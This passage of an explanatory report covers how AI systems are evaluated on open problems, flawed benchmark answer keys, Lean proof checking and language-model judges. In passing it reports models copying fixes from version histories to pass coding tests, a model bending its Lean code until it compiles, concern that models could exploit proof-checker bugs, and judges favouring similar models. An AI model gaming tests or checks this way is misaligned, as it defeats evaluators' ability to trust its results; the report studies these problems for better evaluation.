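If the program records every outcome correctly, p is 0.7 and the advantage is 0.01. The difference between the two scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so an evaluator needs about 340 independent questions for the advantage to be twice its standard error. If the program records the wrong outcome for a random 5% of questions, p falls to 0.68 and the advantage to 0.006, and the evaluator needs about 970 questions. An error rate of 12.5% reduces the advantage to zero.

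The need for so many questions is a strong reason to automate writing them. The evaluator must also either wait for the events to happen, or use events from after the solver's training data ends and block any search that would reveal the results. Chance also limits what the test can measure. Even a forecaster who knew each event's true probability would average 0.21, and an evaluator who doesn't know those probabilities can't tell how close a solver is to that limit.

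### Neglected questions and obscure answers

A question can stay open for years because it is hard or because few people have tried it. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until Bloom's website made them better known. The solutions were straightforward variations on familiar techniques. The filters in UQ do not reliably separate these cases because views and votes measure interest in a question, not effort to answer it. Some UQ questions ask for the title of a science fiction book from a partial account of the plot. Thousands of people may view such a question even though none of them has read the book.

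Epoch AI asks the mathematicians who contribute open problems how many people have seriously tried to solve them. For the pilot set, the estimates ranged from 2–4 people to 50–100. The contributors also guessed how long the best-qualified mathematician would need for an even chance of solving each problem. These guesses ranged from a few weeks to ten years, and the contributors generally warned that they might be worthless.

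The answer may also exist already in a paper that nobody connected with the question. A solver that finds it has done something useful, but the result is better evidence of its ability to search than of its ability to do mathematics. First Proof tried its candidate questions on models first, which can catch some of these cases, but a more capable model may find a paper that the earlier ones missed. Someone may also have left an answer in a comment on the question. The models that filtered the UQ questions would have missed it, because they read only the title, the question and the site's name.

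### What a score of zero means

Epoch AI estimates that at least 10%, and probably less than 40%, of its Open Problems have no solution that the checking programs could accept. On a set of 50 problems, the highest possible score would therefore probably be between 30 and 45. If a system solves none of them, the mathematics may have been too hard for it, or it may have spent some of its time looking for mathematical objects that don't exist.

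A system can lose points on FrontierMath Erdős even when it has worked out the mathematics, because it has to write the proof in Lean. An OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about points at unit distance, in 18 pages. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. A model might find such an argument and use up its $300 budget before it could write the formal proof.

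Chance also affects the scores. GPT-6 Astra solved one of its two scored problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. The other models had only one attempt at each, so a model with a 50% chance of solving each of the two, and no chance of solving any other problem, would score zero a quarter of the time.

A score of zero also doesn't mean that the problems will stay unsolved for long. Four of the five systems scored zero when FrontierMath Erdős launched, but two months later a quarter of its conjectures had been settled.

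### A shrinking supply

Once a question is solved, it can't be used in future tests. OpenAI says that within weeks its agents solved at least 372 of the 4,000 long-standing problems it gave them (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). Only 127 of the solutions came with formal proofs. The company has not said which problems its agents failed to solve, so an outside evaluator can't collect them to make a harder test.

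Evaluators may also not know that a question has been answered, because some solutions stay private. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had solved part of a famous problem about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. The company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports. Epoch AI plans to drop problems from a comparison if someone solved them before a model's training data ends. Evaluators can't do this for solutions they don't know about, and a developer could train a model on a proof that nobody outside the company has seen.

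Using open problems as tests may also harm mathematics. In an open letter, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned that AI companies risk closing off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 of their colleagues have signed the letter.

### How much of the collecting can be automated

A program can do most of the work of producing forecasting questions, since news keeps arriving and events settle the answers. It can also do most of the filtering for a collection like UQ, where rules and models cut 3 million questions to 7,685 before reviewers considered individual ones. Nie and colleagues can draw replacements from the roughly 7,200 that the reviewers left out, though these would probably be weaker on average.

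Models can also turn existing lists of conjectures into formal test questions. Adamczewski and Bloom describe OEIS Open, a set of 492 conjectures that a program translated into Lean from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. They say its mathematical significance is uncertain because nobody chose the conjectures for their importance. Bloom chose his 68 problems himself, and he describes his judgement as very personal and subjective. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, a favourite topic of his and Erdős's, so a single new idea could conceivably settle all seven.

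First Proof relies most on people, since each problem requires a mathematician to prove something new and keep it private until the test. One pair of contributors to the second batch spent four to five months of serious effort on the result behind their problem.

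## Finding broken questions and wrong answer keys

Unlike unsolved questions, most test questions have an answer key, and if the key is wrong, a correct response is marked wrong. These errors often go unnoticed in hard tests because few people can check the answers. Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share of faulty questions further.

### How selection concentrates errors

Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, of which 40 are broken. A model that solves 95% of the 960 sound questions fails 48 of them, and the evaluator also marks it wrong on all 40 broken ones. If the builder keeps only these 88 failures, 45% of the finished test is broken, against 4% at the start. In general, if b is the share of broken questions and a is the model's accuracy on the sound ones, the broken share of its failures is

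b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − a)).

For a model that solves only half the sound questions, the result is 8%.

Even a perfect solver would score only 48 out of 88 on this test, or 55%. A solver that can answer 36 of the 48 sound questions, or 75%, would score 41%, so the test shrinks the gap between the two from 25 percentage points to 14. The ranking can also reverse if a solver has memorised some of the wrong keys or makes the same mistakes as the question writers. If it answers 40 sound questions correctly and reproduces 10 wrong keys, it scores 50 and beats the perfect solver.

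*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of filter. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models would fail. About 13,000 questions passed, and 2,500 ended up in the public test. If one in 25 attempts had been broken and all the broken ones had passed, they would have made up more than a fifth of the 13,000. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, so contributors had good reason to look for anything that defeated the models. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

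### FrontierMath

Mathematicians had reviewed every FrontierMath problem before Epoch AI launched the benchmark in November 2024. A second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, which Epoch AI compared to the rate in other major benchmarks. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. After human checks, Epoch AI released a corrected edition on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

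The 2024 estimate was probably far too low. Problems added later or a broader definition of an error may explain some of the difference, but are unlikely to explain an eightfold increase. A second mathematician who reads a solution for a few hours can easily miss the same unstated assumption as the first.

Nineteen of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest set, needed correction or removal. If all 19 faults had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a model that solved every problem would have scored 62% on the old edition. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch AI, while evaluating GPT-5.2, found two Tier 4 problems on which it had wrongly denied the model credit. Because only 48 problems were in use, those two were worth about four percentage points.

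Epoch AI was auditing its own test, so it had full access to the problems and their authors but also a reputation to protect. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, owns the 300 problems it first commissioned and sells models that the test ranks. Epoch AI later acknowledged, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, that it had not been clear about this arrangement at first. The corrections did not obviously favour OpenAI. Scores rose for all the models, and their ranking stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. But outsiders can't check most of the corrections because all but 12 of the problems are private.

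### Two programming tests

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source software projects. The solver sees the code and a description of a bug, and must write a fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works, so they serve as the answer key. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 from 1,699 older tasks, with three software engineers reviewing each one.

In February 2026 the company published a new audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a working fix fails if it uses any other name. In another,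 the description covers one bug but the tests check the fixes for three.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for a strong model. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of all 500. If none of them were solvable from the description, a model that hadn't seen the fixes could score at most about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning showed that it had memorized a parameter name from the software's release notes. A broken task can therefore expose contamination, since a model that passes it may have seen the original fix.

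OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that test too and withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents that could run the code examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). The two reviews were not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own opinions.

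Some broken tasks must be passable, since a model passed 80.3% of the tasks and even the lower count of broken ones leaves only 72.6% sound. The engineers found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, more than twice the agents' figure. Models can also cheat. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the rating firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

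OpenAI sells programming models that lose points when a test rejects good solutions, so it benefits from finding such faults. It also reported that its models had seen some of the answers, which did not help its case. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of all SWE-bench Pro tasks, put the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15–24%. The auditor reported the problem to the test's maintainers and got no reply.

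### Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that don't need an image. It used its own agent, Crow, and outside experts (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers and supported about half. For the remaining 20% or so, the result depended on interpretation. FutureHouse blamed the errors on the rule that questions had to defeat the models. It had an interest in showing that only a careful literature search could expose these errors, because that would advertise its product.

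Before releasing the test, the organisers had experts review 300 questions, removed or revised others with similar faults, and then reviewed another 300. From this they estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the public test. After FutureHouse's audit, they reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, when they counted a question as disputed if even one reviewer disagreed with the answer, so much of the gap between the two audits comes from how they count disagreement. The organisers also let each question's author respond to objections. This can bring up evidence that a reviewer missed, but it lets someone who may have won a prize for the question influence the review.

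In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are tested on it. Outside experts judged the question, answer and worked solution separately, several models attempted each question eight times, and Alibaba's own reviewers made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not resolve the other 689. Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which is not used in scoring, so these figures do not mean that three-quarters of the test was wrong.

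The table shows scores on the text-only questions. "Repaired" means that the reviewers changed the question or the answer.

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
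| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The gain on all questions is about a quarter of the gain on repaired ones, which implies that the reviewers repaired about a quarter of the text-only questions. These six models stayed in the same order, but some gaps narrowed. For example, GPT-5.2 was 7 points behind Gemini before the repairs and 5 points behind afterwards. Some gains in the paper's text differ from those in its table by up to about one point, so small differences between models mean little.

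### A screening procedure

These audits suggest an order of work for anyone building a hard test.

The builder should first have several people or models solve each question without seeing the answer key. The models should come from different developers and try each question more than once. This finds keys that competent solvers don't reproduce, but it misses mistakes that the solvers share with the question writer and gives little information about questions that nobody can solve.

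Next, someone should inspect every question on which the solvers agree with each other but not with the key. They should compare the solvers' worked solution with the key's line by line to find the step where they differ. MathDuels gives this job to one of its contestants. Ask-E repeated its marking with a model from outside the contest, and using an outside model is safer. This inspection misses questions that can reasonably be read in several ways, because solvers who read them differently will give different answers.

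A separate review can catch many ambiguous questions. Reviewers write down every assumption they need to reach an answer, then try to construct a second reading that leads to a different one. For programming tasks, they compare the hidden tests with the description. They also need access to the code, because a detail missing from the description may be obvious from nearby files. A builder who edits existing questions, as HARDEN does, must repeat the review for each edited version. Specialists can still overlook a convention that everyone in their field takes for granted, or object to wording that would mislead nobody.

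Experts should then review a random sample of the questions that seem fine, as well as the suspect ones. In OpenAI's SWE-bench Pro audit, reviewers examined only the 286 flagged tasks, so nobody knows how many of the other 445 are broken. If engineers had reviewed 100 of those and found 5 broken, the best estimate would be 22 broken tasks among the 445, raising the benchmark's overall error rate by 3 percentage points. If they had found none, the true rate among unflagged tasks would probably be below 3%. Reviewing a random sample still misses errors that the reviewers can't spot, which seems to be why Epoch AI's 2024 estimate was wrong.

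Finally, the builder should publish the corrections, give the new edition its own version number and rescore earlier models on it. Otherwise, readers could mistake higher scores caused by a corrected key for progress in the models. Epoch AI kept the old edition of FrontierMath available and recalculated scores for a selection of models. Humanity's Last Exam offered rewards for reported errors and announced HLE-Rolling, an edition with ongoing updates. Publication doesn't stop people from quoting scores on the old edition, and if the corrections include the answers, future models may train on them. For a private test, the builder can publish the number and type of corrections, but outsiders have to take the details on trust.

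### When a model contradicts the key

The formula for the selection effect also shows how likely a question is to be broken when a model disagrees with the answer key. In the example, the strong model disagreed with the key on 88 questions, of which 40 were broken, so each disagreement had a 45% chance of indicating a broken question. A model that could solve only 10% of the sound questions would disagree with the key on 904 questions, and only about 4% of those would be broken, which is hardly better than picking questions at random. When FrontierMath launched, the leading models solved less than 2% of it, so their answers were almost useless for checking the key, but by 2026 the leading models were strong enough to help.

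A second model's agreement is useful evidence against the answer key only if the two models rarely make the same mistakes. Suppose the second model gives the same contradicting answer as the first on 30 of the 40 broken questions and 6 of the 48 sound ones. Of the 36 questions on which they agree against the key, 30 are then broken. If the models share misconceptions and also agree on 30 of the 48 sound questions, only 30 of 60 are broken, which is barely better than using one model alone. Asking the same model again provides even weaker evidence, because it tends to repeat its mistakes.

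The model's confidence might also help identify wrong answer keys. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues later repaired, GPT-5.2 had often been confident in answers that didn't match the original key. But confidence doesn't prove that a key is wrong, since Phan and colleagues found that the models of early 2025 were often confident in wrong answers throughout the test.

Most importantly, the model should supply something that a person can check. The forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reproduces several of FutureHouse's objections, which vary in strength. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the key is oganesson. Chemists predict that oganesson is a solid, and geochemistry papers from that year don't count it as part of the Earth's matter. Anyone can look these sources up. According to another key, adult snakeflies (a small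 group of predatory insects) have been seen feeding on nectar. FutureHouse's main argument was that it could find no record of this, which is much weaker evidence. During the official review, one expert sometimes produced a decades-old paper confirming an answer after the others had missed it. Some contributors also based questions on their own experiments, which no literature search would find.

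A disagreement should therefore count against the key when it is supported by a counterexample, a repeatable calculation, a source that directly contradicts the answer, or a specific error in the key's worked solution. In mathematics and programming, this evidence can be conclusive. Without such evidence, the builder should mark the question as unsettled and report scores with and without the unsettled questions. Zhai and colleagues' 689 unsettled questions make up more than a quarter of the test and include most of the problem questions in physics, engineering and the humanities.

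### Revising a test towards what models believe

When models help correct an answer key, the test can end up measuring whether models agree with one another instead of whether they are right. An example from Zhai and colleagues shows how this could happen. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. The question asks what share of the words would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original key was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. The reviewers changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. But the question describes a practical check of a working system, and an engineer who ran it might well see a figure just below 1. The reviewers may have swapped an answer based on experience for the textbook one, which is also the answer a model is most likely to give.

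The scores leave the same doubt about the repairs as a whole. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on the repaired questions and, as implied by its overall scores, only about 24% on the others. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47% and about 32% respectively, while Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on both. The selection effect could explain this, since a broken question passes the filter without being hard and may be easy once repaired. The same pattern would appear if the reviewers had favoured answers that most models give. To tell these explanations apart, new experts would have to solve a sample of the repaired questions without seeing the old key, the new key or any model's answer.

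The person who decides between two answers should also not know which one came from a model. If a developer's models helped revise a test, the developer should also publish those models' scores on the original version and leave the models out of any ranking based on the revised one. FutureHouse's corrected set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, contains only questions that both people and FutureHouse's own tools validated, so it is a poor basis for comparing those tools with a competitor's.

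Checking only the questions that models fail creates a bias even if every correction is right. Suppose 10 more of the original 1,000 questions have wrong keys that match the strong model's answers. An audit of the model's 88 failures would fix the 40 known errors but miss these 10. The model would still get credit for its 10 wrong answers, and a better solver that answered those questions correctly would be marked wrong. Reviewers can find such errors only by also checking questions that the model appears to have answered correctly.

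## Grading answers the evaluator could not have produced

To grade an answer to an unsolved problem, or a new proof, the evaluator has to examine the response itself, because there is no answer key to compare it with. Sometimes a program can test the answer directly, or the solver can supply a proof that a computer can check. Otherwise the evaluator has to rely on the opinions of other models or human experts, which are weaker evidence.

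### Answers that a program can check

Suppose a solver multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and returns a table C. The standard method takes a billion multiplications. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the answer with about three million. The checker picks a random column of 0s and 1s, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times the same column. If C is correct, the two results always match. If C contains an error, they differ at least half the time, so a wrong table has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 tests, each with a new random column.

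Checks like this work only when the solver can supply something to test. A solver can support a claim that five numbers on a list add up to a given total by naming them. If it claims that no five do, it has no such example to give, and the checker may have to try every set of five. Similarly, a program can compare the lengths of two delivery routes, which is enough to rank the solvers that proposed them but usually not to tell whether an even shorter route exists.

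A program also tests only the properties written into it, which is how incomplete fixes passed the tests in SWE-bench Pro. If it checks only the final number, it doesn't test whether the solver's reasoning was sound or would work on the next problem. Many of the answers people want, such as a legal opinion or an explanation of a historical event, have no property that a program could test. Performance on checkable tasks may not carry over to these, partly because developers train models on checkable tasks. Mint's account of how AI learned mathematics attributes some of the rapid progress to answers being either right or wrong, which lets models learn from their mistakes.

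### What a proof assistant guarantees

A proof can show that no solution exists or that a statement holds in every case, which a direct test can't. With Lean, the proof assistant used for FrontierMath Erdős, a person or model writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a programming language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from basic axioms, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. An evaluator can then rely on the result even if they couldn't have found the proof and can't follow it.

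The guarantee covers only the statement as written in Lean. Suppose a test asks a system to prove or disprove that (a − b) + b = a for all whole numbers a and b. If the translator uses Lean's natural numbers, which start at zero, subtraction never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and adding 5 gives 5 instead of 3. A system could disprove this formal version in one line, and Lean would accept the disproof even though the intended claim is true. Someone therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

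The largest example so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, declares full confidence in the proof based on four checks.

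1. The statement is right. Lean's shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, already contained the hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement, and not a different one under the same name. Volunteers put Mathlib's version in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
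4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted the exported copy, which malicious code in the original files could not have affected.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a log showing that one independent checker, nanoda, accepted the whole proof in under half an hour. Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge had not added an extra assumption. He ran these checks with Claude Code, which is built on the same family of models that helped find the proof, but other people reached the same result separately.

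A mistake in the kernel could still let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a brief surge of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen a model try this unless asked. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different people, which are unlikely to contain the same bug. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, one of them Breitner's own, also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Those formal proofs assume standard set theory, as most of mathematics does.

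Reading the formal statement is harder when it needs long definitions. The five physicists examining OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory exists in a strict mathematical sense accepted it on 10 November, 15 days after the company announced it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had checked that the formal statement corresponded to the problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. The committee has published about a million lines of Lean, so others can repeat the check, but it has not published the written proof. Its approval depends on having correctly read the formal statement, which has to spell out what it means for such a theory to exist.

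### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem allows. The work took around 10,000 AI agents about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours turning the result into a Lean proof. OpenAI published the Lean code and a written paper.

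Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean code does not confirm the paper. They begin with a small example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra a bad argument for this claim, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This factorization is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, while the original expression gives 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

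They then compared parts of OpenAI's paper with the code. In one estimate, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the code requires m + 5, so it is a weaker result. The paper and the code also bound the effect of the fluid's pressure by different arguments and get different bounds. Neither mismatch casts doubt on the theorem, because the Lean proof needs only estimates strong enough for its own argument. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger estimate elsewhere can't cite the Lean code in support.

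Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They attribute the mismatches to the model revising its code until Lean accepts some proof of the theorem, whether or not it follows the paper. If a step in the paper is false, the model can succeed only by departing from it. They also argue that translating mathematics faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do. That result concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't prevent experts from comparing a particular paper with its code. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Hansen himself thinks the code does solve the problem.

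So by early October, four weeks after the announcement, outside mathematicians had good reason to believe the theorem but less reason to trust every step of the paper. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". Its rules require that a solution be in print for at least two years and win general acceptance, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

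On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, claimed a stronger result, a blow-up without any outside force. Their 79-page paper relies on a file of numerical data they had not yet released. Two days later nobody outside the team had checked the claim, even though the Riemann proof, released the same day and much longer, had already passed every check.

### The 722 manuscripts

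OpenAI's release of 6 October posed a different problem because it contained 722 manuscripts. They fall into 372 groups of related results, and about a third of these groups had formal proofs at first. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* gives a later count of about 42% of the main results. That count excludes supporting papers, so it can't be used to work out how many individual manuscripts have a formal proof.

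Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and affected the other two. The revisions fixed proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the release, but that figure is a poor estimate of the overall error rate because one day was not enough time to read the rest.

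A formal proof of the final theorem might not have exposed the sign error. If a translator can work around the mistake, as the chatbot did with the bad factors, the theorem gets a valid formal proof and the mistake stays in the manuscript. More than half of the main results have no formal proof, so even their theorems depend on the written argument. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the collection, but that the group has not endorsed the results.

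### Models as judges

Most questions in UQ, the collection from Stack Exchange, have answers that neither a program nor Lean can check. Nie and colleagues therefore built validators, procedures that use language models to try to rule out wrong answers without an answer key. The validators combine strategies at three levels.

- At the lowest level, a model judges whether the answer is correct and complete, looks for factual and logical errors, or guesses the question from the answer and compares its guess with the real one. The last check catches answers that don't address the question.
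- At the middle level, the model makes the same judgement several times, or reconsiders its first verdict.
- At the highest level, a rule combines the verdicts. The validator may require a majority or a unanimous vote, or pass the answer through a series of stages and reject it at the first failure.

The researchers tested the validators on five models' answers to 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which they used because its questions come with answer keys. Some of those keys are wrong, which adds noise to the results. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the validator accepts.

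| Validator | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple request | 13.3% | 90.8% | 21.6% |
| o3, simple request | 20.7% | 78.5% | 58.1% |
| o3, three stages, each check run three times | 31.0% | 34.4% | 81.7% |
| o3, three stages, each check run five times | 26.2% | 25.4% | 81.5% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in stages, both must accept | 40.0% | 24.6% | 85.4% |

The accuracy column is misleading because so few of the answers were right. Most of the recall figures are multiples of 1/65 (24.6% is 16 out of 65), which implies that 65 of the 500 answers were correct. A validator that rejected every answer would never find a correct one, but it would be right 435 times out of 500, or 87% of the time, and have higher accuracy than every validator in the table.

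The best validator accepted 40 answers, of which 16 were correct. Its precision of 40% is about three times the 13% that an evaluator would get by picking answers at random. A reviewer who reads only the accepted answers saves a lot of time, but most of those answers are wrong, and the reviewer never sees 49 of the 65 correct ones. Claude with a simple request accepted about 445 of the 500 answers, so its approval was almost no evidence that an answer was correct.

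The same problem affects one of the paper's main arguments for validators, that models improve faster at judging answers than at producing them. On one set of questions, o3 answered 20% correctly but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy. The two figures aren't comparable, because judging only requires a yes or no. If about 20% of the other models' answers were also correct, rejecting them all would have been 80% accurate.

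Precision also falls when correct answers become rarer. The o3 validator that ran each check three times accepted about 34% of correct answers and 11% of wrong ones. At those rates, its precision is the 31% shown in the table if 13% of the answers are correct, but drops to about 11% if only 4% are.

Something similar seems to have happened when the researchers used this validator on UQ itself. The validator passed at least one answer on 144 of the 500 questions. Human reviewers examined 91 of those questions and found correct answers to 10, or 11%. Six of the 10 were in mathematics. A common fault in the rest was citing a paper that doesn't exist, which the validator missed but a simple search would catch. The reviewers checked three answers from the "diamond" set, and none was correct. The 53 questions they didn't examine may have been harder to verify, so the 11% may not apply to them.

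In a smaller check, reviewers and the validator both judged four models' answers to 25 UQ questions, and agreed on 98 of the 100 answers. This is weak evidence that the validator is accurate, because the reviewers accepted only one answer, so a validator that rejected everything would have agreed with them on 99.

Rankings based on validators are also unreliable. With simple prompts, Gemini strongly overrated its own answers, OpenAI's models overrated one another's, and Claude overrated every model's. The staged validator removed most of this bias. Across rankings from six validators of different strengths, four different models came first. Only the strongest validator reproduced the true order, and on unsolved questions an evaluator would not know which validator to trust. A model's ability to answer questions is a poor guide to how well it judges answers, since o3 was worse than Gemini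 2.5 Pro at answering but better at judging.

These models are from 2025. Judges and the systems they grade have both become more capable since then, and a strong solver's wrong answers are likely to be harder to spot.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Agreement among judges, or among models that contradict an answer key, is strong evidence only if they rarely make the same mistakes. Suppose 130 of 1,000 answers are correct, and three judges each accept 80% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. If the judges' mistakes are independent, all three will accept about 67 of the correct answers and about one of the 870 wrong ones, so almost every answer they all accept will be right.

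Now suppose the judges share a misconception that makes all three accept the same 5% of the wrong answers. Each judge still accepts 10% of the wrong answers in total, so none looks worse on its own. But they now unanimously accept about 44 wrong answers along with the 67 correct ones, and precision falls from 99% to 60%. Adding a fourth judge with the same misconception would not remove those 44.

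Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Simple agreement is a poor measure, because two accurate models agree mostly by both being right. Their measure compares the observed agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show. In simplified form it is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

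Two models that each answer 90% of four-choice questions correctly should agree about 81% of the time if they are independent. If they agree 90% of the time, the similarity measure is about 0.46, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical answers. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They also found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, so a judge can be biased towards a system, even one from another company.

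*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from data on more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-choice question, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Some of the excess may come from errors in the answer key, which would be harmless. Some may arise because one wrong choice is often more tempting than the others, but this still matters to an evaluator, who needs a second judge to catch tempting wrong answers.

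The UQ results fit this pattern, though they don't prove it. Asking o3 once whether an answer was correct gave a precision of 22%, and requiring five models to agree raised this only to 25%. Shared mistakes could explain the small gain, but so could weak judges, since Claude and o3-mini each accepted around 80% of the wrong answers. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to test the judges together on questions with known answers and count how often they all accept the same wrong answer.

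### Expert graders

Human experts can judge arguments that nobody has formalised, but they are scarce and slow. They also sometimes disagree, as they did when grading First Proof's second batch. Howlett reports that the organisers paid the graders and brought them together at Harvard for two days in June 2026. Reviewing a typical mathematics paper takes half a year or more. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading AI-written solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task".

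If all 30 specialists worked for both days, they spent 60 working days on at most 40 proofs (four systems and ten problems), or about a day and a half on each. At that rate, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take one full-time reviewer more than 1,000 working days, or over four years, and no single reviewer would know all the fields involved. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most of those results took an average of about three hours of computing on the scale of ChatGPT Pro.

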